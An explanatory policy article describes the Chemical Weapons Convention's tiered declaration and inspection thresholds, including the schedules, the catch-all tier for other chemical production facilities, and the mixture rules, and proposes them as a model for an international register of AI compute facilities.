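# Chemical Weapons Convention declaration thresholds as a model for tiered registration of AI compute facilities

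## The treaty's declaration system and the idea of a compute register

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons, requires its members to destroy any they own, and opens parts of the civilian chemical industry to international inspection. It entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. The OPCW's staff, called the Secretariat, receive declarations from governments and send inspectors to check them. A country bound by the treaty is called a State Party, and there were 193 in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, lists four countries that were not States Parties in September 2025. Israel had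 signed but not ratified the treaty, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed it.

Several recent proposals would similarly have governments report the places that house large numbers of AI chips. The Convention is a useful precedent because its members have had to decide which of many ordinary factories to declare and which declared ones to inspect, and they have argued about both questions since the 1990s.

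### A ban defined by purpose

The text of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* has 24 articles and three annexes. Article II defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical or precursor, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is one whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. A precursor is a reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

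This way of defining the ban is called the general purpose criterion. The Trench, a specialist site on chemical weapons, gives the example of a common chemical element that the treaty does not prohibit as such, but that becomes a chemical weapon when released to harm people. Chlorine, for example, is very widely used in industry and is on none of the treaty's lists, but attackers have used it as a weapon in recent years, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes. Tear gas is also unlisted, and police may use it, but the treaty bans its use as a method of warfare. The United Kingdom's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by its Department for Energy Security & Net Zero in November 2026, accuses Russia of using tear gas this way in Ukraine.

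OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* states that any chemical intended for weapons purposes counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on the Convention's lists. The US government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, explains that the drafters defined chemical weapons this way to cover agents that nobody had yet invented. It also predicted that most States Parties would still look to the lists when deciding what counts as a weapon.

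A ban of this kind is hard to verify because a chemical's intended use can't be determined by looking at it. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of pen ink and also a precursor of mustard agents, and some chemical plant equipment can be converted to weapons production, as PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* points out. The United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile by July 2023, but new weapons could still come from a small purpose-built laboratory or a repurposed factory. The treaty covers makers of ink, pesticides and plastics because their factories could be repurposed in this way.

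### From the company to the inspector

Article VI, *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, gives every State Party the right to make, keep, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. Each State Party must ensure that nobody on its territory uses them for anything else, and must open certain facilities to verification through checks on declared data and site visits. The Secretariat, which carries out the verification, must avoid undue intrusion and protect confidential information. States Parties must not let the system hamper their economic or technological development.

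The OPCW's scrutiny of a facility depends on the facility's tier. Schedule 1 lists toxic chemicals, such as the toxin ricin, that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that can be used to make weapons and have some legitimate uses, but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that can also be used to make weapons but that industry produces in bulk for ordinary purposes. The catch-all tier covers sites that make more than a set tonnage of discrete organic chemicals (roughly, single identifiable carbon compounds) that appear in none of the schedules. The treaty calls such a site an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) and covers it because of what it could make.

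The cycle begins when a company works out what it produced and reports this to its government. The treaty binds states, not firms, so each State Party must pass laws to make companies comply. It must also set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW on its behalf. Under India's implementing bill, available on the legal database Indian Kanoon, the National Authority collects the data, checks declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, and coordinates the OPCW's inspections. The bill also requires anyone engaged in relevant activities to register.

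The government must then submit an initial declaration within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for that country, and further declarations every year. For a site that makes a Schedule 3 chemical, the declaration lists the operator, the address, the site's plants and their main activities, the chemical and the purpose of making it. The amount is given only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so the Secretariat learns the scale of production but not the company's exact output.

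The Secretariat chooses some of the declared sites to inspect. For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, it must give the State Party at least 120 hours' notice, and the inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors compare what they find with the declaration and look for any sign of a Schedule 1 chemical, the only finding that would suggest a problem more serious than poor record-keeping. OPCW describes these routine visits as cooperative events rather than investigations. According to OPCW, the Secretariat had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 States Parties by the end of August 2025, or roughly 170 a year since 1997.

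Under the treaty, a *plant site* is a whole works or factory under one operational control, including its offices, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. A *plant* is a relatively self-contained building or area within the site that contains one or more production units, and a site may have many plants. Some of the treaty's thresholds apply to the output of one plant and others to the output of the whole site, so whether a given tonnage triggers a declaration can depend on how a company spreads its production.

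The treaty also separates the duty to declare from liability to routine inspection. A site with one plant that makes 50 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must be declared but is not open to routine inspection, because declaration starts above 30 tonnes and inspection above 200. States Parties had to declare other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), the catch-all tier, from the start, but inspections of them would begin only in the fourth year after entry into force unless the Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, decided otherwise. A declaration takes less effort than an inspection, so a register's designer can require declarations from many more sites than an inspectorate could visit.

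Routine inspections cover only places that a government has declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but the OPCW reports that its Secretariat could never verify the declaration as accurate and complete. The Secretariat has since concluded that the former Syrian authorities tried to mislead it about the extent of the programme. Syria's declaration concerned weapons, but a declaration of civilian industry could mislead in the same way. For undeclared places, the treaty provides challenge inspections. Any State Party may request one anywhere on another's territory, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority. No State Party had requested one as of the OPCW's 2025 paper.

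### Compute, and what a register of it would be for

"Compute" usually means the capacity of the specialised hardware used to train and run large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how this hardware is organised. An AI chip is a processor that efficiently carries out the calculations needed to develop or run AI systems; the standard example is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. The chip sits on a circuit board with its memory, a server contains several boards, and a cluster consists of many interconnected servers. A data centre is a facility that hosts one or more clusters. In the Convention's terms, a data centre corresponds roughly to a plant site and a cluster to a plant. The match is only rough because a fast enough network can join chips in different buildings into one machine.

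FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A count of FLOP measures the size of a computing job, such as training a model, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is the rate at which hardware can perform these operations. An H100 has a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (the number format common in AI work), so 1,000 of them have a peak rate of about 10^18 FLOP/s. Over a day (86,400 seconds), they could perform at most 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Real jobs do not keep every chip busy all the time, and at an assumed 40 per cent of peak, the day's total is about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A cluster ten times as large could do the same work in about a tenth of the time.

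A job is therefore measured in FLOP and a facility in FLOP/s. The Convention similarly distinguishes production, which is what a plant actually made, from production capacity, which is what it could make in a year. Its thresholds for Schedule 3 chemicals and for OCPFs use production. A register of compute facilities would tend to use capacity, because an inspector can check the number of chips in a building before anyone has run a job on them.

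As in chemistry, the same equipment can serve permitted and prohibited purposes. A cluster can train a weather model one month and a system that some future agreement forbids the next, with no visible change to the racks. To check whether others are complying with a rule on AI development, a government first needs to know where the large clusters are, who runs them and how big they are. A register would provide this information and give inspectors a list of sites to choose from. It would also make concealment itself a breach, so the discovery of a large undeclared cluster would be grounds for complaint even if nobody could prove what its owner had used it for. However, AI has no agreed ban like the one that chemical declarations support, which makes it harder to decide which facilities are worth watching.

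*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which chip owners and data centre operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are, with an update at every sale. It also proposes a registry of data centres, which could include facilities that hold no AI chips now but could later be repurposed for AI, almost the same idea as the treaty's catch-all category. One cut-off it suggests is power consumption above 1 megawatt, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. It rates both registries as highly feasible within a year, though this seems to refer to building them, not to getting rival states to join.

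*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. Under this draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to locate and inventory their larger chip clusters and consolidate them into monitored facilities. They would give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and would keep counting broken chips as working until a coordinating body had arranged to certify their destruction. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every such cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. The Convention has nearly the same rule for the points of entry that States Parties designate for its inspectors.

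As of December 2026, no international register of AI compute facilities appears to exist. Some jurisdictions have rules that refer to training compute, but these impose duties on companies towards their own regulators and do not require states to declare anything to each other. The closest substitutes are public research datasets. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites two from the research institute Epoch AI, one on the owners of AI chips and one on frontier data centres. No treaty requires governments to supply or correct the data in them.

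A compute register modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention first needs thresholds for how large a facility must be before it owes a declaration, and how much larger before inspectors may visit. It also needs a catch-all tier, because thresholds tied to a list miss facilities that handle nothing on the list but could still do the work of concern. In the chemical case, that tier supplies most of the declarations. The register's staff must process the declarations and judge from a few lines of data which sites matter. Since inspectors can visit only a fraction of the sites, the register needs a selection method that the states receiving inspections agree to. The lists and thresholds must also be revised, because they describe the technology of the year they were negotiated, and AI chips change much faster than bulk chemicals do.

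## Setting thresholds by risk: Schedules 1, 2 and 3

Under the Convention, the amount of a chemical that triggers a declaration depends on which schedule the chemical is on. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists the criteria that States Parties must consider when they place a chemical on one of the three schedules, but it gives no formula for scoring them. Some criteria concern how harmful the chemical is or how close it is to a finished weapon, and others concern how much of it ordinary industry makes.

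### What puts a chemical on a schedule

A chemical is a candidate for Schedule 1 if a state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. It is also a candidate if it poses a high risk for another reason, such as closely resembling a listed agent in structure or being the precursor for the last step in making one. A third criterion is that the chemical has little or no peaceful use. The nerve agent sarin meets all three criteria.

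Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry does not make in bulk and that pose a significant risk because they are toxic or are important precursors. Part A lists three toxic chemicals, and part B lists precursors such as thiodiglycol, which is found in pen ink.

Schedule 3, the list for bulk industrial chemicals, includes former weapons such as phosgene. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, so it meets the first criterion for Schedule 1, but the plastics industry now makes it in bulk. The schedules reflect both toxicity and how much legitimate business a strict rule would disrupt, so phosgene is in a lower tier than thiodiglycol even though it is far more poisonous.

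Many entries cover a family of chemicals rather than a single one, and the family can be wide. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025), a guide for American companies from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US declaration system, includes a Schedule 2 entry for chemicals with a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group but to no further carbon atoms, unless they are already on Schedule 1. Schedule 2 also exempts a few members of its families by name, such as the pesticide fonofos. A company can't always tell whether a product is on a schedule by searching for its name, so the Bureau accepts written requests for a ruling, which must normally include the chemical's structural formula.

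### The quantities

The quantities are in the treaty's Verification Annex. On the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI* covers Schedule 1, *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* covers Schedule 2, and *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII* covers Schedule 3.

| Chemical and facility | Activity that counts | Declaration | Routine inspection | Legal limit |
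|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, single small-scale facility | Production | Any amount | Every declared facility | 1 tonne for the whole country |
| Schedule 1, one other facility for protective purposes | Production | Any amount | Every declared facility | 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 1, research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | Production | More than 100 g a year | Every declared facility | 10 kg a year |
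| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk (BZ, an incapacitating agent) | Production, processing or consumption | More than 1 kg a year | More than 10 kg a year | None |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Production, processing or consumption | More than 100 kg a year | More than 1 tonne a year | None |
| Schedule 2, part B | Production, processing or consumption | More than 1 tonne a year | More than 10 tonnes a year | None |
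| Schedule 3 | Production | More than 30 tonnes a year | More than 200 tonnes a year | None |

Of the three Schedule 1 figures, only 100 g is a declaration threshold, while 10 kg and 1 tonne are ceilings. A State Party may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in any year. Production normally takes place at a "single small-scale facility", which the government must approve and whose reaction vessels may hold no more than 100 litres each. The treaty allows limited production elsewhere, and laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine need not declare it. This exemption does not cover work for protective purposes, such as testing masks and detectors. OPCW (2020) explains that these rules also apply to the chemicals that States Parties added to Schedule 1 in 2019.

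Schedules 2 and 3 have no ceiling, because the treaty does not try to limit how much of these chemicals industry makes. Instead, they have thresholds for declaration and higher ones for inspection. For Schedule 2, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, as the United Kingdom's National Authority notes in its guidance to companies (UKNA, 2025). India's National Authority (NACWC) describes the factor of ten as general, but for Schedule 3 the ratio is 200 to 30, or about 6.7.

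The thresholds also cover different periods. A Schedule 3 site counts if it passed 30 tonnes in the previous calendar year or expects to in the next one. A Schedule 2 site counts if it passed its threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next. A company that used 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol once and then cut back remains open to inspection for three years, which makes it harder to avoid a visit by pausing production.

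It is unclear whether the 30-tonne threshold applies to each plant or to the whole site. Part VIII requires a declaration from sites with "one or more plants" that made more than 30 tonnes. UKNA's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) instead describes the threshold as 30 tonnes "produced over the entire site", and gives the example of three plants making 10, 5 and 6 tonnes, which need no declaration because the total is 21. Under the American regulations, published by eCFR, a site adds up only the plants that each made more than 30 tonnes. A site with three plants making 15 tonnes each would therefore have to declare under the British guidance, because the total is 45 tonnes, but not under the American regulations. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) can't settle this difference, because it is non-binding and acknowledges that countries have their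 own laws on declarations. On the American reading, a company could avoid declaring by spreading production over enough plants, and an AI company could similarly avoid registration by spreading its compute over enough clusters if a register measured each one separately.

### Why Schedule 2 follows the chemical to its users

The last three rows of the table differ in the activities they count as well as in quantity. OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008), an earlier edition of its guidance, repeats the treaty's definitions. *Production* means forming a chemical through a reaction. *Processing* means a physical operation, such as purification or mixing into a product, that doesn't convert the chemical into another. *Consumption* means converting it into another chemical. A company that never made a chemical can therefore have to declare it under Schedule 2, but only producers make Schedule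 3 declarations.

The Annex does not explain the difference, but the inspection aims suggest a reason. At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors must check that nobody has diverted the chemical to prohibited activities, so they need to know where it went after it left the plant that made it. The register therefore has to include buyers as well. Part VIII does not list diversion among the aims of a Schedule 3 inspection. A second explanation is the number of users. Schedule 2 chemicals should have few, because by definition they are not made in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 includes triethanolamine, a common ingredient of detergents and cosmetics, and registering every factory that mixes it into a product would bring in many harmless businesses.

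This choice leaves a gap in the OPCW's information. A company could buy 500 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 precursor, and convert all of it into something else without owing a Schedule 3 declaration. The plant may still have to be declared under the catch-all tier because of what it makes. States Parties must also declare national totals of Schedule 3 production, imports and exports, broken down by trading partner, so a large international purchase should appear in the country's figures even though the buyer is not identified.

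The Conference has had to decide what counts as production or consumption in unclear cases. Under a 2004 decision, production includes intermediates that a plant makes and uses up within one continuous process, provided they are stable enough to isolate. Without this rule, a plant could make a scheduled precursor in large amounts and declare nothing because the chemical never left the pipes. Destroying a Schedule 2 chemical in a waste-treatment system counts as consumption, but packaging it does not count as processing.

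Recycling needed a formula, because a plant that regenerates a chemical and uses it again could otherwise count the same kilogram many times. A Schedule 2 plant of this kind owes a declaration when

X + Y > declaration threshold,

where, for a continuous process, X is the amount present in the vessels and process streams, and Y is the amount added during the year to replace losses. If 700 kg of a part B precursor circulates in the system and the plant tops it up with 400 kg a year, the sum is 1.1 tonnes, just over the 1-tonne threshold. The regeneration step does not count as production.

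### How closely inspectors look

The tiers also determine what an inspection involves. Schedule 1 facilities receive "systematic verification", which combines inspections with monitoring instruments installed on site. At least 180 days before a new facility starts work, the government must send the Secretariat a technical description with an equipment list. UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms facing inspection, notes that a Schedule 1 inspection has no time limit and that the OPCW has to give only 24 hours' notice before its inspectors arrive in the country.

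Schedule 2 sites get 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last up to 96 hours. Inspectors make an initial visit to every site above the inspection threshold and assess the risk it poses, considering the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts normally stored, the plant's capacity and how easily someone could convert it to make or fill weapons. This assessment influences how often they return, up to two inspections a year. The OPCW and the government then normally sign a facility agreement that sets the inspection procedures. Inspectors have a right to see relevant records and must take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

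Schedule 3 inspections are lighter. The Secretariat selects sites at random, with some weighting, so a site above 200 tonnes may never be inspected. A facility agreement is required only if the inspected country asks for one. Inspectors may take samples, but they see records only if both sides agree that this would help. With 120 hours' notice and a 24-hour limit, the inspection is closer to a spot check than an audit. In UKNA's experience, Schedule 1 sites in the United Kingdom are inspected every two to three years on average and Schedule 2 sites every three to four, but it considers it impossible to estimate how often a Schedule 3 site will be inspected.

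Declarations become less detailed in the same order. A Schedule 2 declaration gives exact totals and, for a producer, the plant's capacity, while a Schedule 3 declaration gives a production range and omits capacity. The Secretariat therefore has the least information about the sites where inspectors also have the weakest rights to records.

### Mixtures

Many companies handle scheduled chemicals only in mixtures. Parts VII and VIII generally exempt mixtures with a low concentration of a scheduled chemical, unless the chemical is easy enough to recover, and its total weight great enough, to pose a risk. The treaty left the Conference to decide which percentages count as low. Part VI has no such exemption for Schedule 1 chemicals.

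For Schedule 3 and part B of Schedule 2, the Conference set the concentration limit at 30 per cent in May 2000. Mixtures at or below the limit do not count. Above it, only the weight of the contained chemical counts, so 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution counts as 7.8 tonnes. A company could therefore process 1,000 tonnes of a 30 per cent mixture, containing 300 tonnes of a part B precursor, without declaring it, but would have to declare 4 tonnes of a 31 per cent mixture, which contains 1.24 tonnes. A single percentage is easy to apply, but it does not account for either of the factors in the treaty, total weight and ease of recovery.

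The concentration limit exempts some companies but not others. An ink maker that starts with pure thiodiglycol and dilutes it to 20 per cent is still processing the pure chemical under the treaty's definitions, so it must file a declaration once it passes 1 tonne. A customer that works only with the finished ink does not have to declare it.

The concentration limit for part A of Schedule 2 took longer to settle, and OPCW guidance from November 2008 still listed it as under consideration. In 2009 the Conference adopted a guideline that exempts any mixture with 1 per cent or less of a part A chemical, whatever its weight. A mixture with between 1 and 10 per cent is exempt only if the year's total of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold. Above 10 per cent, the ordinary declaration thresholds apply. Unlike the flat 30 per cent rule, this guideline takes some account of total weight.

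Countries did not adopt the new limits at the same time. The United States had exempted part A mixtures below 30 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) asked companies what it would cost them to switch to a two-tier exemption, and issued the final rule twelve years later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The Bureau notes that the few chemicals affected include PFIB, a toxic waste gas from the production of fluoromonomers (building blocks for fluorine-containing plastics). For example, a plant that produces 20 tonnes of waste a year containing 15 per cent PFIB produces 3 tonnes of PFIB. It would have had nothing to declare as a Schedule 2 site under the old American limit, but would have to declare under the OPCW guideline. Inspectors could also visit, because 3 tonnes is above the 1-tonne inspection threshold.

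The figures 1, 10 and 30 per cent also appear in the trade rules, with different meanings. The treaty bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, but the Conference exempted products containing 1 per cent or less of a part A chemical or 10 per cent or less of a part B chemical. A product with 20 per cent thiodiglycol is exempt from declaration but subject to the trade ban, unless it is packaged as a consumer good. Exports to non-members of products containing more than 30 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical need an end-use certificate.

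### An invented plant site

Imagine a site with a research laboratory, an ink plant and two plants that make triethanolamine.

A laboratory that makes 60 g a year of HN2, a Schedule 1 nitrogen mustard long used as a cancer drug, does not have to declare it because the amount is under 100 g. If it planned to make 150 g, it would need government approval, and the Secretariat would need a technical description 180 days in advance. The American handbook sets the deadline for companies at 200 days in advance, which leaves the government 20 days to pass the description on.

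The ink plant processes 14 tonnes of a 60 per cent thiodiglycol solution, which contains 8.4 tonnes of the chemical. This is above the 1-tonne declaration threshold, so the plant must declare it, but this year's figure alone does not make the plant open to inspection. If it processed 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol two years ago, the three-year rule makes it inspectable now. If the company decides in June to raise this year's amount above the figure it declared in advance, its government must tell the OPCW at least five days before the increase begins.

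The triethanolamine plants make 180 and 45 tonnes. Each exceeds the 30-tonne declaration threshold, so the site must declare. The site is also subject to inspection because its total of 225 tonnes exceeds the 200-tonne threshold for a whole site. The declaration gives production as a range of 200 to 1,000 tonnes. The company also buys and uses 300 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, which adds nothing to its Schedule 3 declaration.

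The site is therefore subject to two inspection regimes, with different notice periods and inspectors' rights. Neither declaration includes the laboratory, which handles the most dangerous chemical on the site. Inspectors who came to inspect the ink or the triethanolamine would be looking for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, but the 60 g would be lawful if they found it.

### Two variables and several duties

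For each hazard class, the Convention sets one quantity above which a facility must file a declaration and another, equal or higher, above which it may be inspected. For Schedule 1 the two thresholds are the same. Other duties, such as trade restrictions, have their own limits. A company can look up its obligations by hazard class and quantity, and negotiators can raise the inspection threshold to save money without losing declarations from facilities below it.

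The drawback of this simplicity is that the treaty applies the Schedule 2 and 3 thresholds to each chemical separately, without adding up risk across chemicals or schedules. A site could process 0.9 tonnes each of five part B precursors and owe no Schedule 2 declaration. Another could process 9.9 tonnes of one such precursor and make 190 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, just below both inspection thresholds, and not be subject to routine inspection under either schedule. Only the Schedule 1 limits apply to all the schedule's chemicals together.

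Neither the guidelines for the schedules nor Parts VI to VIII explain how the drafters chose 100 g, 1 tonne or 30 tonnes. The thresholds look more like negotiated round numbers than the results of a calculation. Within Schedule 2 they rise by factors of ten or a hundred, and every Schedule 3 chemical has the same threshold. A calculation based on toxicity would be very unlikely to give phosgene and triethanolamine the same 30 tonnes. The treaty therefore gives the designers of a compute register no method for converting danger into a quantity, and they would have to justify each threshold from the capabilities of AI hardware.

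## Adding a catch-all tier: plants that make unlisted organic chemicals

A factory that makes an unlisted pesticide has no obligations under Schedules 1, 2 or 3, even if its operators could make a nerve agent in the same reactors. The catch-all tier, called "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), is meant to cover such factories.

### The gap in the lists

Negotiators agreed on the idea of three schedules in the mid-1980s. Later in the decade, several governments ran trial inspections of their own industry. Mathews (2008), an Australian defence scientist who took part in the drafting, recounts these trials in *Other Chemical Production Facilities Inspections*. Some of the plants inspected made organophosphorus pesticides, and others were multipurpose plants, where operators can rearrange the equipment to make different products. None made a scheduled chemical, but their owners could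 readily have adapted them to do so. In the same years, Iraq was using both kinds of plant in its weapons programme. By 1990 the negotiators recognised a "verification gap" and concluded that the treaty had to cover plants capable of making chemical weapons, whatever they were making at the time.

The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook for chemical companies, also cites the process equipment as the reason for the tier. Mathews uses five common reactions to illustrate the overlap between civilian and weapons production.

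| Reaction | Agents it can help to make | Ordinary products |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorination | Sulfur mustard, nitrogen mustard, lewisite, sarin, VX | Insecticides, dyes, solvents, medicines |
| Fluorination | Sarin, soman | Refrigerants, anaesthetic gases, polymers, medicines |
| Phosphorylation | Tabun, sarin, VX | Insecticides, flame retardants, oil additives |
| Esterification | Sarin, tabun, BZ | Solvents, flavours, medicines |
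| Alkylation | Sarin, soman, VX | Flame retardants, oil additives, petrochemicals |

The problem has probably grown since the negotiations. In *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, a report on a NATO workshop, Pearson (2002) noted that highly flexible multipurpose plants were becoming more common worldwide.

According to Mathews, negotiators tried late in the talks to compare the risk from OCPFs with the risk from facilities handling scheduled chemicals, but found it too difficult. One example was comparing a small laboratory making 1 gram of sarin a year with a multipurpose plant making thousands of tonnes of pesticide that could readily switch to sarin. The negotiators left such comparisons to the future Secretariat, which could draw on experience from inspections. The new tier's position after Schedule 3 in the treaty therefore does not mean that they judged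 its plants to be the least dangerous.

### What Part IX requires

The treaty defines a discrete organic chemical (DOC) as any carbon compound, other than carbon oxides, carbon sulfides and metal carbonates, that can be identified by its name, its structural formula if known, and its registry number if it has one. This covers most of what people think of as chemicals, from acetone to aspirin. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) point out that it also covers cyanide salts, which chemists usually regard as inorganic. The definition excludes polymers because they are made of repeating units and so are not "discrete" compounds. A PSF chemical is an unscheduled DOC that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

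Part IX of the Verification Annex, which appears in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, an online copy from the Federation of American Scientists, has two tests. A State Party must declare a plant site if, in the previous calendar year, either

- the site produced by synthesis more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled DOCs in total; or
- at least one plant on the site produced by synthesis more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical.

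The 200-tonne test applies to a site's total production of unscheduled DOCs. This avoids a weakness of the Schedule 2 and 3 thresholds, under which a company can stay just below the limit for several chemicals at once. The 30-tonne test has the same weakness because it applies to each chemical in each plant separately.

Every site above 200 tonnes in total is open to routine inspection. For sites declared under the PSF test, Part IX sets a separate inspection threshold of 200 tonnes of one PSF chemical in one plant. Both PSF figures match those for Schedule 3. The separate inspection threshold seems to add nothing, because PSF chemicals are also DOCs, and a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of one already puts its site above the general threshold. Sites with a PSF plant and a total output of 200 tonnes or less are the only ones that governments must declare but inspectors cannot routinely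 visit. At the end of 2024, only 176 of the 4,617 declarable OCPFs were not open to inspection (OPCW, 2025).

At an inspected site, the team concentrates on the plants that make DOCs, especially PSF plants. The host government has the right to manage access to these plants, and the inspectors must negotiate with it to see other parts of the site. Their access to records is as limited as under Schedule 3.

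Part IX leaves out sites that made only hydrocarbons or only explosives. Hydrocarbons contain only carbon and hydrogen, so the first exclusion exempts most oil refining. The annex does not explain either exclusion.

A company also has to know which tonnes to count. Under the British guidance, an intermediate does not count if the plant that makes it fully converts it into another DOC within the same process, but it does count if it is sent to another plant on the site. Suppose a site makes 150 tonnes of an intermediate and turns it into 120 tonnes of solvent. If one plant carries out the whole process, the total is 120 tonnes and the company has nothing to report. If a second plant carries out the last step, the total is 270 tonnes and the site becomes declarable and open to inspection, even though the chemistry and final output are the same.

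For scheduled chemicals, making an intermediate of this kind counts as production if the intermediate is stable enough to isolate. The difference makes sense because the schedules are meant to track particular dangerous chemicals, while DOC tonnage is only a rough measure of a site's size. When the end product is not a DOC, the company counts the last DOC made on the way to it. For example, a site that makes methyl acrylate and turns all of it into a polymer must still report the methyl acrylate.

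### Why phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine

Part IX does not explain why it singles out these three elements, but the schedules suggest the reason. The nerve agents sarin and soman contain phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and tabun contains phosphorus. Sulfur is also found in sulfur mustard. A plant that makes a phosphorus-based insecticide may already have staff who are used to phosphorylation and equipment that can withstand it. The same reaction is a step towards making tabun, sarin and VX.

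The three elements do not cover every agent. Lewisite (an arsenic compound), the nitrogen mustards and BZ contain no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Chlorination is useful for more of the agents in Mathews's table than any other reaction, but Part IX does not single out chlorine, probably because industry uses it so widely that a chlorine test would have picked out too many plants to be useful.

The test also covers harmless products. Sodium xylenesulphonate, a detergent ingredient, is a PSF chemical because it contains sulfur. Polytetrafluoroethylene, the non-stick coating, contains a lot of fluorine but does not count because it is a polymer, although the fluorinated compound it is made from could count.

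The test is useful because a company can apply it by reading a chemical formula. Nobody has to judge how easily a plant could switch to making weapons, which two governments might well disagree about. A compute register would need a similar proxy that an operator can report without a technical argument and that still gives some indication of what its cluster could do.

### What the declaration contains

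A company that has passed one of the thresholds gives its government little more than a directory entry. For each site, the declaration contains:

- the name of the site and of the company that owns or operates it;
- its precise location, including the address;
- its main activities;
- the approximate number of plants making DOCs;
- total DOC output, as under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes or above 10,000 tonnes; and
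- for sites that meet the PSF test, the number of PSF plants and the output range of each, starting with "under 200 tonnes".

The declaration does not name the chemicals. In the United Kingdom, companies describe their main activities with three-digit product group codes. Each code covers a broad family, and the guidance states that the typical chemicals listed under a code are only examples. Code 516 means "other organic chemicals", and companies may use it only when no other code fits. Part IX does not require a plant's production capacity, the reactions it carries out or a description of its equipment.

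Commercial secrecy probably explains part of this. In Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), Ralf Trapp, an OPCW planning officer, recalls that the chemical industry strongly supported the treaty but wanted it to respect the industry's interests. Other governments can also see the lists, because the Secretariat must pass them to any State Party that asks.

Even so, the omissions are awkward, because the tier exists to cover versatile equipment and the declaration does not show whether a plant has any. Mathews reported that some of the OCPFs inspected by 2008 had not been relevant to the treaty, which he attributed to the limited information under "main activities". He suggested that declarations should also state the production processes and whether each plant is dedicated to one product or multipurpose. Neither addition would require a company to name its products.

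The information is also out of date when it arrives. Governments have 90 days from the start of each year to update their lists. The update covers only the previous year and includes no forecast like those for Schedules 2 and 3. A plant that opened in January 2025 would not have had to appear on the list until the end of March 2026.

### Three invented sites

A site whose single plant makes only acetone, at 60,000 tonnes a year, would produce 300 times the threshold. Its government would have to declare it, and inspectors could visit. The declaration would put the site in the top output range. However, a large plant built around one reaction is usually hard to use for anything else, so inspectors would probably have little interest in this site.

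The second site also has one plant, a small one that makes phosphorus-based pesticides in batches and changes product every few weeks. The negotiators worried about this kind of plant. How the rules treat it in a given year depends on the orders it receives.

| Output in the year | Total | Declaration | PSF plants listed | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pesticides, 25 tonnes each | 125 tonnes | No | – | No |
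| One pesticide at 35 tonnes, four at 25 tonnes | 135 tonnes | Yes | 1 | No |
| Eight pesticides, 29 tonnes each | 232 tonnes | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| One pesticide at 210 tonnes | 210 tonnes | Yes | 1 | Yes |

The plant in the first row does not appear on the register, though it could probably switch to a nerve agent far more easily than the acetone plant could. The plant in the third row makes 232 tonnes of phosphorus compounds, but the declaration shows no PSF plants because no single product exceeds 30 tonnes. The British guidance confirms that such a plant counts towards the number of DOC plants and the total tonnage, but not towards the number of PSF plants. Part IX therefore works least well for plants that divide their output among many products, as versatile plants tend to do.

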